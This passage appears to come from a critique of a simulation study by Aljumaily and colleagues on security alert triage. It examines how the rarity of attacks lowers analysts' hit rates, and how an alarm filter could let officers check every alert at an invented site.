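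The model also keeps the analysts' hit rate at 90% however rare attacks are. In the simulation, 2% of events are attacks, so about 12% of alerts are real. If 0.01% of events were attacks, about 0.07% of alerts would be real. Under the logarithmic relation from the baggage experiment, the analysts' hit rate would then fall from 90% to about 59%, and full review would detect only about 58% of attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed accuracy is a limitation and suggest modelling fatigue from too many alerts, but they do not suggest modelling the effect of rarity.

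Their model suggests another use for a filter. The invented site cannot send an officer to all 274 alarms a day, so it has to rely on the operator's judgment from the screen. The filter would leave about 14 alarms a day, or five per eight-hour shift, and an officer might be able to check every one. The site would then investigate 98% of the threats that set off a sensor, compared with the 85% that operators would detect even with the logarithmic improvement. But the officer would still have to arrive in time and recognise the intruder, and only one in 511 trips would be for a real threat.
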